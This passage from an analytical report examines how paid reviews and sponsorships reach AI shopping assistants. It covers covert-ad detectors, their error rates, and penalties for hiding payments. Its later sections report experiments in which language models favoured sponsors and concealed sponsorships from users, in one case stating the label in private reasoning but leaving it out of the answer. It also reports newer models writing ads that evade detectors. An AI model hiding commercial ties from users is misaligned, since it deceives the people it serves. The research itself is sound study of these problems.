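Here q is the chance that a seller gets caught, F is the cost to the seller if caught, V is the number of visits, s₀ and s₁ are the shares without and with the label, and m is the margin on each sale. If investigators catch one seller in 50, F has to exceed $250,000.

The drop of five points is somewhat larger than the drops Allouah and colleagues measured. Starting from 20 per cent, their estimates imply a fall to 17.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.3 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 16.1 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, the seller would gain between about $2,100 and $3,900 by hiding the label. But a popular product may get far more than 10,000 visits, and the gain grows with every visit while a fixed fine stays the same.

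Existing penalties are often too small or too unlikely to outweigh such gains. The Chinese regulators' fines of about $7,250 would deter the cushion seller only if the chance of getting caught were above 69 per cent. In the United States, Machinima and Lord & Taylor paid nothing for a first offence. The maximum civil penalty for one violation of the FTC's 2024 rule would deter the seller if the chance of getting caught were about 10 per cent, but that rule probably doesn't cover paid articles on outside sites.

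In many shops the platform adds the label, so the seller cannot remove it. The seller could instead pay for an expert's recommendation or a favourable ranking on another site, as the office chair maker does when it pays for a review. Agents seem to reward these endorsements, which reach them without a label unless the publisher adds one. If the review were labelled, the agent might mark down the product for the word "Sponsored" and also stop treating the review as independent praise.

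Platforms may also be tempted to sell badges like "Overall Pick". If agents avoid labelled slots, advertisers will pay less for those slots, and the badge will become more valuable. With GPT-4.1, a product that would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of being chosen has an 8.0 per cent chance with the label and a 19.9 per cent chance with the badge. A shop that sold the badge would be acting much as LendEDU did when it sold places in its rankings, and the FTC could treat the badge as deceptive on the same grounds.

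### Labels that agents can check

The incentive could change if agents checked labels and penalized concealment more than disclosure. Suppose an operator excludes the cushion seller from the next 10,000 visits whenever it discovers a hidden payment. An honest seller would have earned $15,000 from those visits, so hiding the payment to gain $5,000 stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes one in three. If the exclusion lasts for 100,000 visits, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent. An operator with many users can cost a seller more than a small fine would, without going to court.

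The operator can also reduce what the seller gains by hiding. If agents withheld credit for paid placement but otherwise judged labelled products normally, the label might lower a product's selection rate by one percentage point instead of five. The gain from concealment would fall to $1,000, so a fine a fifth as large would deter the seller. An honest seller would earn more, $19,000 from 10,000 visits, so exclusion for that many visits would make hiding unprofitable once the chance of discovery passed about 5 per cent, rather than one in three. Honest sellers would then have a reason to want checks, which would remove rivals who hide their payments.

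*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) models a related problem, in which merchants write false product descriptions and the platform can't observe the truth. The platform first announces how it will penalise merchants, and each merchant then decides how much to exaggerate. Exaggeration makes a listing more attractive but leads to complaints that damage the merchant's reputation and reduce later sales. The platform sets the penalty using only reputations and complaints, and must allow for false complaints to avoid punishing honest merchants.

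Such a system is better at catching false claims than hidden payments. A buyer whose cushion falls apart will complain, but a buyer whose cushion is good won't suspect that the seller paid for the review that led to the recommendation. To catch hidden payments, the operator would need other evidence, such as commission codes in links, publishers' signed declarations or reports from rivals. It would also need to let sellers appeal, because a false report from a rival could hurt an honest seller as much as a true report would hurt a dishonest one.

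## Whether a model can recognise unlabelled paid text

Operators can penalise hidden payments only if they find them. A model might read a disclosure in the text, infer from the style that the text is promotional, or find evidence elsewhere that somebody paid for it. Models are good at reading disclosures and fairly good at judging style, but no model can detect a payment from text that carries no trace of it.

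Researchers usually score detectors by precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of ads that the detector catches. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, for example, has an F1 of 0.72.

### Reading a disclosure

Even a small model can learn to find disclosures. Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, trained one on about 2,000 passages from YouTube video descriptions. It recognised disclosures with an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.86 for a list of keywords such as "#ad" and "sponsored". A second model, with an F1 of 0.99, distinguished disclosures that explained the payment, such as "I earn a small commission", from those that did not, such as "Support me by clicking below".

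Models agree much less on whether a disclosure is good enough for its audience. For *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026) collected 3,360 YouTube videos with sponsored segments, from channels likely to reach children and teenagers. GPT-5.4 marked possible legal problems in the videos, and GPT-5.6-luna repeated the work on 504 of them. GPT-5.4 called the disclosure inadequate in 118 of the 504, and GPT-5.6-luna agreed on only 20 of those 118.

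### How often there is a disclosure to read

Affiliates have long tended not to disclose their commissions. *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018) found a low overall rate of disclosure on both platforms. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, cite a disclosure rate of about 10 per cent from the same line of research.

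The disclosure rate has improved since then but remains low. Sun and colleagues examined 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024. Of the English-language videos with affiliate links, 54 per cent had no written disclosure, and only 12 per cent clearly met the FTC's standard. That share rose from 5.5 per cent before 2018 to 14.5 per cent afterwards. Channels with more than a million subscribers did worse than smaller ones. A common fault was a notice such as "some of the links below are affiliate links", which doesn't identify which links are meant. A model that read such a notice correctly still couldn't tell a buyer whether the link to the chair earned a commission.

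Estimates of how much influencer advertising is undisclosed vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, estimated that 96 per cent of sponsored posts on Twitter carried no disclosure, or at least 82 per cent on their most cautious method. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) classified 12.3 per cent of all the posts it studied, sponsored or not, as undisclosed ads, so the two figures don't conflict. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Across Platforms and Languages*, found that Dutch influencers with larger audiences were not necessarily more compliant with disclosure rules.

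YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" label was missing from 45.5 per cent of the ChildSafeAds videos in July 2026. Some of those creators disclosed the sponsorship in other ways, but GPT-5.4 found no disclosure in the available text for about 15 per cent of the videos. Bertaglia and colleagues found the videos through SponsorBlock, a browser extension whose users mark sponsored segments so that others can skip them. The sample therefore excludes ads that those users did not recognise.

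Platforms can raise the disclosure rate by adding the label themselves. When creators tag a product through YouTube's shopping feature, YouTube automatically tells viewers that the creator earns a commission. In 2024, 62 per cent of the affiliate videos that Sun and colleagues collected from YouTube's Shopping section disclosed clearly, compared with 13 per cent in a sample drawn mostly from links on Reddit. The feature may not explain the whole difference, because creators who join the shopping programme may already be more careful.

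### Inferring promotion from style

Without a disclosure, a model has to judge from the writing whether a text is paid. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual signs of a covert ad: exaggerated praise, a clickbait headline, a focus on one brand and directions for buying the product. Ordinary posts are more likely to compare brands and mention faults. The chair review could pass as an ordinary post if it discussed two rival chairs and complained about the armrests.

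Zheng and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,992 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, of which 12.3 per cent were covert ads. They had removed posts with advertising labels and deliberately kept many ordinary posts about products. The best model without further training, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 0.60. It identified 84 per cent of the ads, but fewer than half of the posts it flagged were ads. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.76 after training on the posts. It still tended to miss clues in the comments, such as a shopping link. An assistant that retrieved only the post would not have access to those clues.

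The correct answers in this test were the judgements of five students who labelled the posts. A student working alone got 78 per cent of a set of agreed test questions right, and majority voting on the harder posts raised that to 94 per cent. Nobody checked whether a company had paid, so the scores measure how well a model matches careful readers, who can be fooled.

In another test, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, asked models to judge 1,143 Instagram posts under Dutch advertising rules. The posts were 592 disclosed ads with the disclosures removed, 127 hidden ads and 424 ordinary posts. Experts had separated the hidden ads from the ordinary posts.

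Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached an F1 of 0.93 and GPT-5 nano 0.92. On 95 posts where the experts had disagreed or been unsure, both models' best score was 0.80. A simple statistical model that counted words and phrases dropped much further, from 0.88 to 0.57. Giving the models the full text of the rules did not reliably help. GPT-5 nano identified 87 per cent of the hidden ads when given only the names of the rules, but 76 per cent when given the rules and official explanations.

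The high scores may depend on a cue specific to Instagram. About 94 per cent of the hidden ads mentioned another account, often a brand's, compared with 13 per cent of the ordinary posts. A rule that flagged every post with such a mention would have done about as well as Gemini on those two groups. The cue would not help identify paid chair reviews, because all chair reviews name the chair.

### When the style changes

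Sellers can also change their style to avoid detection. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the detection of ads in AI search answers in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. The reader in this setting would be a person with an ad blocker. They trained their detectors on a public collection of answers from services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, some of which contained ads inserted by language models.

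For the test, Heineking and colleagues had models write new ads for the same products and insert them into the same answers. Each ad was overt or covert and appealed to emotion or reason. A covert, rational ad names the product smoothly as one option and gives a practical reason to choose it. The table lists three of the seven detectors and the share of ads each one caught.

| Detector | Ads in the original style (%) | Covert, rational ads by newer models (%) |
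|---|---|---|
| Random forest, based on the words in each sentence | 91.4 | 43.0 |
| MPNet, which classifies pairs of sentences | 92.6 | 59.2 |
| ModernBERT, which classifies each word in context | 99.8 | 98.9 |

Covert ads were significantly harder to detect than overt ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and rational ads were harder to detect than emotional ones in 20. Emotional ads may be easier to detect because they use extra vocabulary to set a mood. The random forest was affected most because it relied on particular words, but it is also the kind of lightweight program that could run on a phone.

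ModernBERT's result shows that a change of style need not defeat a detector. But the test favoured it, because every ad was inserted into a finished answer and could stand out from the text around it. A paid review is promotional throughout, and a person may have written it. ModernBERT also did less well at marking exactly which words belonged to the ad, which an ad blocker would need to do to remove the ad without spoiling the answer. Its F1 for that task was 0.80 on the original ads and 0.69 on the covert, rational ones written by newer models.

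### Evidence outside the text

Suppose two sites publish the same 800-word review of a chair. One reviewer bought the chair, and the other took $2,000 from its maker. A detector that reads only the words must give both pages the same score, however capable it is, so a model needs other evidence to tell them apart. If paid and unpaid reviewers are equally likely to write those words, reading the review does not change the odds that its author was paid.

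| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking code in a link | Somebody earns a commission | Whether the commission affected the verdict |
| Discount code | The seller may have a deal with the publisher | Whether the publisher copied a public code |
| Repeated wording across sites | The pages may share a source | Whether it was a paid campaign or a press release |
| Ownership records | The seller and the site have the same owner | Whether separate companies paid each other |

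Some signals that a text is paid for are easy to collect. *Computational Studies in Influencer Marketing* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes one method that looked for sentences containing coupon codes and another that combined wording, images and links between accounts.

Tracking codes are harder to detect because short links hide them. Sun and colleagues had an automated browser click each link and record every redirect on the way to the final page. A classifier then used features such as the number of redirects and the data attached to each address. It identified affiliate links with an F1 of 0.93 to 0.96, while methods that matched known patterns in the visible address reached only 0.18 to 0.23.

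More evidence does not always help a system find legal problems. In the ChildSafeAds competition, teams could use a video's transcript alone or add its description, the channel's name and the promoted product's web page. In the system by Steigerwald and colleagues, adding the product page raised the average score for product categories by 0.116, but the score for legal risks by only 0.013. A shop's page describes the product but seldom the shop's deals with reviewers. The competition contained no unpaid segments, so it did not test whether a system can tell an ad from ordinary content.

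Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose ranking retrieved pages by commercial and other interests before an assistant writes its answer. They note that a page's redirects or public ownership records may reveal such an interest even when the excerpt given to the model does not. Their score for a page is

S = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

I is the strength of the page's interest in the question, A is how one-sided the page is, O is how poorly it discloses the interest, and P is how independent it looks. Each runs from 0 to 1. If a rater who knew about the payment gave the chair review 1, 0.75, 1 and 1, its score would be 0.93. A rater who found no sign of an interest would set I to 0, which would make the whole score 0. The formula can therefore rank only interests that somebody has already found.

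Two reviewers each rated half of a set of 200 real pages, made up of the top ten pages for each of 20 questions. Of the 186 pages they could score, 39 per cent scored 0.5 or higher, the main threshold for closer attention. For questions about which product to buy, the share was 55 per cent. Only one reviewer rated each page, so it is unclear whether another would have agreed.

Even a perfect detector would make an assistant lose useful material. When Zhou and Qian removed every page with a score of at least 0.5, they kept 62 per cent of the evidence, weighted by rank. They also tested a program that predicted from a question's wording alone whether its sources needed closer review. It missed about half of the artificial cases that needed it. They have not yet tested whether the ranking improves an assistant's answers.

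### When most pages are unpaid

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about half the time when it flags a page. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 pages are paid, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It correctly flags 450 of the 500 paid pages, but also flags 475 of the 9,500 unpaid ones. Only 450 of its 925 flags, about 49 per cent, are correct.

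The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common paid pages are. With the same detector, it would be 15 per cent if 1 per cent of pages were paid, and 82 per cent if 20 per cent were. Zhou and Qian's ratings suggest that commercial interests are common among the top results for shopping questions, although a commercial interest does not mean that anyone paid for the article.

The next table applies the 5 per cent share to the detectors in the published tests. The false-flag rates for Zheng's and Heineking's detectors follow from their precision and recall.

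| Detector and test | Ads caught (%) | Unpaid items flagged (%) | Flags correct if 5% are paid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RedNote posts | 92 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, RedNote posts | 84 | 13 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training, RedNote posts | 73 | 3 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the rules, hidden Instagram ads | 93 | 12 | 29 |
| Random forest, ads in the original style | 91 | 5 | 47 |
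| Random forest, covert rational ads by newer models | 43 | 5 | 30 |
| ModernBERT, covert rational ads by newer models | 99 | 0.2 | 96 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored an F1 of 0.93 on a sample where 63 per cent of the posts were ads. If only 5 per cent were ads, more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The trained Qwen model catches fewer ads than GPT-4o but would be far more useful to an operator because it flags few ordinary posts. ModernBERT's 96 per cent would hold only if real paid text were as easy to distinguish as the inserted ads.

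False flags also distort estimates of how much advertising is hidden. In the example, a researcher who simply counted flags would report that 9.25 per cent of pages were paid, nearly twice the true share. The correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

which gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. It works only if the error rates are known for the same kind of page. A classifier's count of undisclosed ads, such as the 12.3 per cent for Instagram, therefore needs an estimate of its errors beside it.

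### What false flags cost honest publishers

In the example, 475 honest pages would lose readers or be given less weight by the assistant because they were written like advertisements. This would mostly hurt enthusiastic reviewers and specialist sites that cover a single brand. Some would learn to add a complaint to every review to avoid suspicion, which would make reviews less sincere. Sellers could do the same, and the detector would become less accurate.

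How much certainty an operator needs depends on what it does with the flag. Excluding flagged pages reduces the total harm only if

p × (harm from keeping a paid page) > (1 − p) × (harm from dropping an honest one)

where p is the chance that a flag is correct. At 49 per cent, keeping a paid page would have to be slightly more harmful than dropping an honest one. That may be true of a page that recommends a dangerous product, but probably not of an accurate chair review with a missing label. Telling the buyer that a site took money when it did not would be a more serious error than ranking it a little lower.

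A safer use of a flag is to start a second check. If the second check had the same error rates and made its errors independently, 94 per cent of the pages flagged by both would be paid, though the pair would catch only 81 per cent of paid pages. Two detectors that judge style would not make independent errors, since a glowing but honest review could mislead both for the same reason. A search for tracking codes or common ownership would be a better second check.

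Publishers would also need a reason they could dispute. Gui and colleagues had two legally trained assistants examine the models' explanations for 60 posts. When given only the names of the rules, the models sometimes cited provisions that don't exist. A senior legal scholar who read four explanations written with the full rules compared them to the work of a rather weak first-year law student. The scholar also pointed out that some legal conditions, such as the relationship between the advertiser and a third party, depend on facts that are not in the post. A tracking code or an ownership record gives the publisher something definite to answer, unlike a remark that the prose sounds promotional.

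### Better detectors and better disguises

More capable models have not consistently been better at detecting paid text. In the RedNote test, models that reason at length before answering had no clear advantage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more ads than GPT-4o mainly because it flagged far more text overall, both ads and non-ads. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

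Newer models also write ads that are harder to detect. Heineking and colleagues compared ads by an older group of models, including GPT-4o, with ads by their successors, including GPT-5 mini. In 17 of 28 comparisons, the detectors caught significantly more of the older models' ads. The newer models may have been better at following the instruction to be subtle, or dropped phrases that the detectors had learned to recognise.

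Sellers have an advantage over detectors because they can test a draft before publishing it. If a detector is public, a GEO firm can have a model rewrite the chair review until the detector no longer flags it, which takes only a few more model calls. An operator can keep its detector private and retrain it on new styles, but a seller can still check whether the assistant starts recommending the chair.

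Better models may help operators more by investigating where a text came from than by judging its style. An agent could follow a review's links, compare its wording with text on other sites and look up who owns the publisher. Rewriting the review would not remove a tracking code from its links or change who is listed as the publisher's owner. But none of these checks would detect a flat fee paid to an unrelated site for an original article.

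## Whether the assistant tells its user who paid

Many commercial publishers state on their pages that they earn money from the products they recommend, so their commercial motive does not need to be detected. An assistant that cites such a page usually shows the publisher's name and a link but not this disclosure, so a buyer sees it only after following the link.

### Disclosures on the pages that assistants cite

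*86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study that the Berlin agency GetCited published in September 2026. GetCited and a research partner wrote 3,334 English shopping questions, such as which payroll software to choose, about 748 types of product and service. In April, an analytics company entered the questions into ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers then loaded every cited page in an automated browser and searched it for 22 signs of commercial content.

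Of the 106,758 citations that could be matched to a page, 25.4 per cent led to a page that disclosed a commercial tie. Most of the disclosures concerned affiliate commissions, which were disclosed on the pages behind 21.4 per cent of all citations. Notices of partner content appeared for 2.9 per cent and advertising labels for 1.8 per cent. The advertising figure is an upper limit because the software also caught phrases such as "employer-sponsored plans".

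| Assistant | Citations leading to a disclosing page (%) | Answers citing at least one (%) | Answers built mostly on them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.1 | 89 | 17 |
| Google AI Overviews | 23.6 | 77 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 22.5 | 91 | 5 |

ChatGPT had the lowest share of citations but the highest share of answers because it cited about 19 pages per answer, roughly twice as many as the others. All three showed the user only a small label with the source's name. The study classified the cited pages, not the wording of the answers, so it doesn't show how often an assistant mentioned a commission.

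GetCited has a stake in the result. It sells companies places in comparison articles on media sites so that assistants will recommend the companies, and a high figure suggests that assistants cite such articles. The same data had appeared in May under its partner's name. But the figure could also be too low, because the software could find only what publishers disclosed. It would miss the paid chair review if the site printed no notice.

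Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026) gives very different figures, with paid and advertorial content at 0.3 per cent of AI citations and unpaid coverage at 84 per cent. Muck Rack also has a different stake, because it sells software to public relations staff, whose job is to win unpaid coverage. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. An earlier Muck Rack report (2025) sorts pages by publisher and document type, so a magazine review that earns a commission would probably count as journalism.

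Academic researchers have found independent evidence that paid text reaches AI answers, though they studied a different kind of text. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO firm. They then searched for the other brands promoted by the accounts that published the articles, and found a network of 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion.

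The researchers then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for recommendations in nine product categories. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 per cent of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve. The share rises to 7.2 per cent if copies on other sites are counted, and to 20 per cent if every page that names the client is counted, including genuine coverage. The network's accounts wrote 18 per cent of the pages cited by Baidu's assistant Wenxin but none of those cited by ChatGPT.

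In a second test, on 14 clients, answers named the client 52 per cent of the time and the category's leading brand 68 per cent. The articles may not have caused the recommendations, since some clients also have independent coverage, and clients that published more were not named more often. A more telling case is Wenxin's ranking of road bikes, which in two of three attempts described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client that the network's accounts had named in 1,185 articles.

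Those articles read like ordinary recommendations, and the accounts behind them pose as news outlets or experts, so an assistant has no notice to pass on. The GetCited study examines notices that do exist but don't reach the user.

Citing a page by name alone may even make it seem more trustworthy. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people often thought the pages Microsoft's Copilot cited were its most relevant sources, although those who opened the links sometimes found them unhelpful or misleading. One participant wondered whether websites paid to appear in the answers.

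Operators are more careful with ads they sell themselves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found no sponsored slots inside the AI Overviews on 7,583 results pages, though 164 of those pages carried a search ad elsewhere. Most of the queries sought information rather than products, so shopping queries would probably bring up more ads.

### A test for omissions

Leaving out a commercial tie is not always a fault. If an assistant takes only the width of a chair from a paid review, few buyers would want to hear about the payment. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a test for the omissions that matter. It examines one question, one source and one answer at a time:

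omission = I × A × M × (1 − D)

I is 1 if there is evidence of a relevant relationship, such as a payment from the chair's maker to the review site. A is 1 if the answer adopts the source's claim, M is 1 if the relationship affects how a reader should interpret that claim, and D is 1 if the answer adequately discloses the relationship. Otherwise each is 0. The result is 1 only when I, A and M are 1 and D is 0.

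An auditor can also mark any of the four as unresolved, which leaves the whole result unresolved. The table shows how the test applies to the office chair.

| What the assistant does with the chair review | I | A | M | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the top ranking from a labelled paid review and gives only a link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Omission |
| Repeats the ranking and adds that the maker paid for the review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No omission |
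| Takes only the chair's width from the review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No omission |
| Lists the review as a source but rejects its verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No omission |
| Repeats the ranking from a review with no label or other record of payment | ? | 1 | ? | 0 | Unresolved |

The last row matters most for undisclosed payments. An auditor who finds no sign of payment may not conclude that the review is independent. The auditor also may not infer a payment from glowing prose, because the test requires evidence that others can check, such as a sponsorship notice or an ownership record.

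This caution makes the test slow to use. Four conditions with three possible values each give 81 combinations, and the test settles only 16. A looser rule could return "no omission" as soon as any condition clearly ruled out an omission, which would settle 66. For example, if an answer plainly rejected the review's verdict, nobody would need to investigate who had paid for the review. The looser rule seems better suited to an operator that has to check many answers, and the stricter one to a regulator that needs a complete file.

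Checking whether the assistant discloses the payment is separate from checking accuracy. An answer can quote the review's ranking word for word, cite it correctly, and still leave out the payment.

Zhou and colleagues ran their software on all 81 combinations and on 192 deliberately faulty records, and it handled every one correctly. This shows that the program follows the rule. They have not tried it on real answers, so the results don't show how often assistants omit a tie or whether two auditors would agree on when a tie matters. To find out, they propose having at least two trained people label each real answer independently.

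### When the operator has a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured disclosure directly in a related situation, where the assistant's own operator has a sponsor. The study gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The operator's instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid it a commission, but didn't strictly require this.

In the first experiment, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. In the second, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they concealed the sponsorship in an average of 65 per cent of cases and the price in only 21 per cent. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

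| Model | Recommended the costlier sponsored flight (%) | Did not disclose the sponsorship (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83 | 37 |
| Qwen3 Next | 70 | 69 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 98 |

The second column of figures averages the conditions in which the researchers tested each model. All five models date from 2025 and now have successors. The model that favoured the sponsor least also disclosed the sponsorship least often when it mentioned a sponsored flight, and the model that favoured the sponsor most disclosed it most often. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that gives fair recommendations will also disclose who pays.

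*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, two of them released in 2026, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 72 per cent of the cases where they brought up a sponsored flight, and the OpenAI models in 69 per cent. The rates for individual models ranged from 55 to 96 per cent.

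Both teams used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether an answer disclosed the sponsorship, and the choice of judge greatly affects the results. Across the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, GPT-4o found a concealed sponsorship in 33 per cent, while the open-weight judge gpt-oss-120b found one in only 5 per cent. The two judges agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, and a regulator would want people to check a sample.

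Maier and colleagues' first attempt mistakenly put concealment at only 3 per cent, because the judge could read the model's private reasoning, where the words "Sponsoring Partners" appeared. The user would never have seen that reasoning. In such cases the model had received the label and repeated it in its reasoning, but left it out of the answer.

These results don't show how often an assistant would tell its user that a review was paid for. In the flight experiments, the operator told the model who the sponsors were and encouraged it to favour them. The office chair's maker gives the assistant no such instruction, so a model might be more likely to mention the payment. It might also be less likely to, because a notice on one of 19 retrieved pages is much easier to miss than a list of sponsors in the operator's instructions. Wu and colleagues did not test retrieval and recommend that others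 do so. The experiments do show that a model can be told about a commercial tie, use that information and still not disclose the tie to the user.

### What users notice

Users rarely realise that somebody is promoting a product if the assistant doesn't tell them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this in an experiment where a fifth of the e-books in the catalogue were sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured.

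| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these people account for most of the low scores. Most people who noticed bias in the ordinary persuasive chatbot could name the right books. Some people may have seen the labels without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased, so the score of 35.1 per cent doesn't mean that only a third saw them.

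The labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of one, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment could not confirm. The chatbot that hid its persuasion sold fewer sponsored books than the one that persuaded openly.

A smaller experiment found the same inattention. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that either showed no ads, wove ads for relevant products into its answers, or wove them in and disclosed them in the corner of the screen. In the disclosure group, 49 per cent did not notice any ads. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way. Participants often noticed a product without thinking of it as an ad.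 They rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, while the disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive.

An operator has a commercial reason not to disclose its own sponsors. It has less reason to hide payments made to others, but a notice beside an answer could still make users trust the assistant less.

In both experiments, the chatbot itself promoted the product. An assistant that merely relies on a paid review isn't promoting anything, so a label on the review would have less persuasion to counteract. Users would also be even less likely to detect the payment without a label, because the assistant's wording would contain no sales pitch.

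### How many users would hear about the payment

With less even rates than 80 per cent throughout, far fewer notices survive the four steps from the label to the user. Suppose 60 per cent of paid reviews carry a label, retrieval delivers 90 per cent of those labels to the model, the model recognises 80 per cent of the labels it receives, and the assistant relays 30 per cent of those it recognises:

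0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.1296

Of 1,000 paid reviews that influence an answer, 600 would have a label. The label would reach the model in 540 cases, the model would recognise it in 432, and the assistant would tell the user about it in 130, or 13 per cent of the original 1,000.

The figures are invented, but two of them can be compared with evidence. The 60 per cent labelling rate is generous, because 54 per cent of the English-language affiliate videos in Sun and colleagues' YouTube study had no written disclosure. The 30 per cent relay rate is close to what the flight experiments imply for an operator's own sponsors, but nobody has measured the rate for paid reviews.

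In this example, perfect relay would raise the share of payments that users are told about from 13 to 43 per cent. Perfect labelling would raise it only to 22 per cent, perfect recognition to 16 and perfect delivery to 14. The operator could therefore achieve more than publishers, but even with perfect relay, the assistant would leave most payments unmentioned unless more publishers labelled their pages.

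Users may also miss a disclosure that the assistant makes. If only half of the users who were told about a payment noticed, roughly as in Tang, Sun and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 7 per cent of all users would know about it.

Partial disclosure could also mislead. Suppose an answer relies on three paid reviews, and each payment has an independent 13 per cent chance of being disclosed. The user would hear about at least one payment 34 per cent of the time, but about all three only 0.2 per cent of the time. A user who reads that one review was paid for may reasonably assume the other two were not.

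### Instructions

The easiest remedy is for the operator to instruct the model to mention any payment disclosed by a source it relies on, but how well that would work is uncertain. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90 per cent of the time. An operator would have to test the instruction on its own model and retest it after every update. *TourMart* (2026), which studies AI travel agents, adds that outsiders cannot audit such internal rules, and that a rule can stop working unnoticed when the model changes.

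Users can also give instructions. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to put all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models. With GPT-4o, an operator instruction to serve only the customer was less effective, lowering the rate from 45 to 26 per cent.

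The request changed what the model recommended, but the researchers did not measure whether it also made the model disclose the sponsorship. The request also gave the model a simple rule, to choose on price, which doesn't suit every purchase. For the office chair, a table would help with prices and dimensions, but the entries for comfort would have to come from reviews. If the model took them from the paid review, the table would make the maker's claims look more neutral. It would be better to ask for a column stating who paid for each source, though the model could fill it in only where the publisher had disclosed the payment and the retrieved text included the disclosure.

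### Training

Developers could train models to disclose without a prompt, by rewarding answers that mention an important tie and penalising those that omit it. Differences in how models behave under the same instructions suggest that training matters. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the operator encouraged models to promote payday lenders, which charge very high rates for short loans, to users in financial trouble. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1 per cent of cases, while every other model tested did so in more than 60 per cent.

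But the same Claude model failed to disclose a sponsorship 98 per cent of the time. Avoiding harmful promotions evidently didn't lead it to disclose ordinary ones, so developers would have to train for disclosure specifically. Models won't necessarily improve as they become more capable, either. Larger models favoured the sponsor less in the Claude and Gemini families, but more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

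The omission test could supply the training signal, if people or models can apply it reliably. Trainers could show a model the same chair review with and without a payment notice, and reward it for disclosing payment only when the notice is present. Without the second version, the model might learn to add "some sources may be sponsored" to every answer, which a careless grader would accept even though it gives the buyer no useful information. Maier and colleagues' judges disagreed with each other, which suggests that automated graders are not yet dependable enough to apply the test alone.

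### The interface

An operator can also tell users about the payment itself. Wen and colleagues propose that assistants mark an answer when a page with a clear commercial signal is among its sources or supports one of its main claims. A short note would explain that a commercial tie doesn't make the information wrong. They recommend testing the wording and placement in experiments that measure whether users understand the tie and whether they look at other sources or products.

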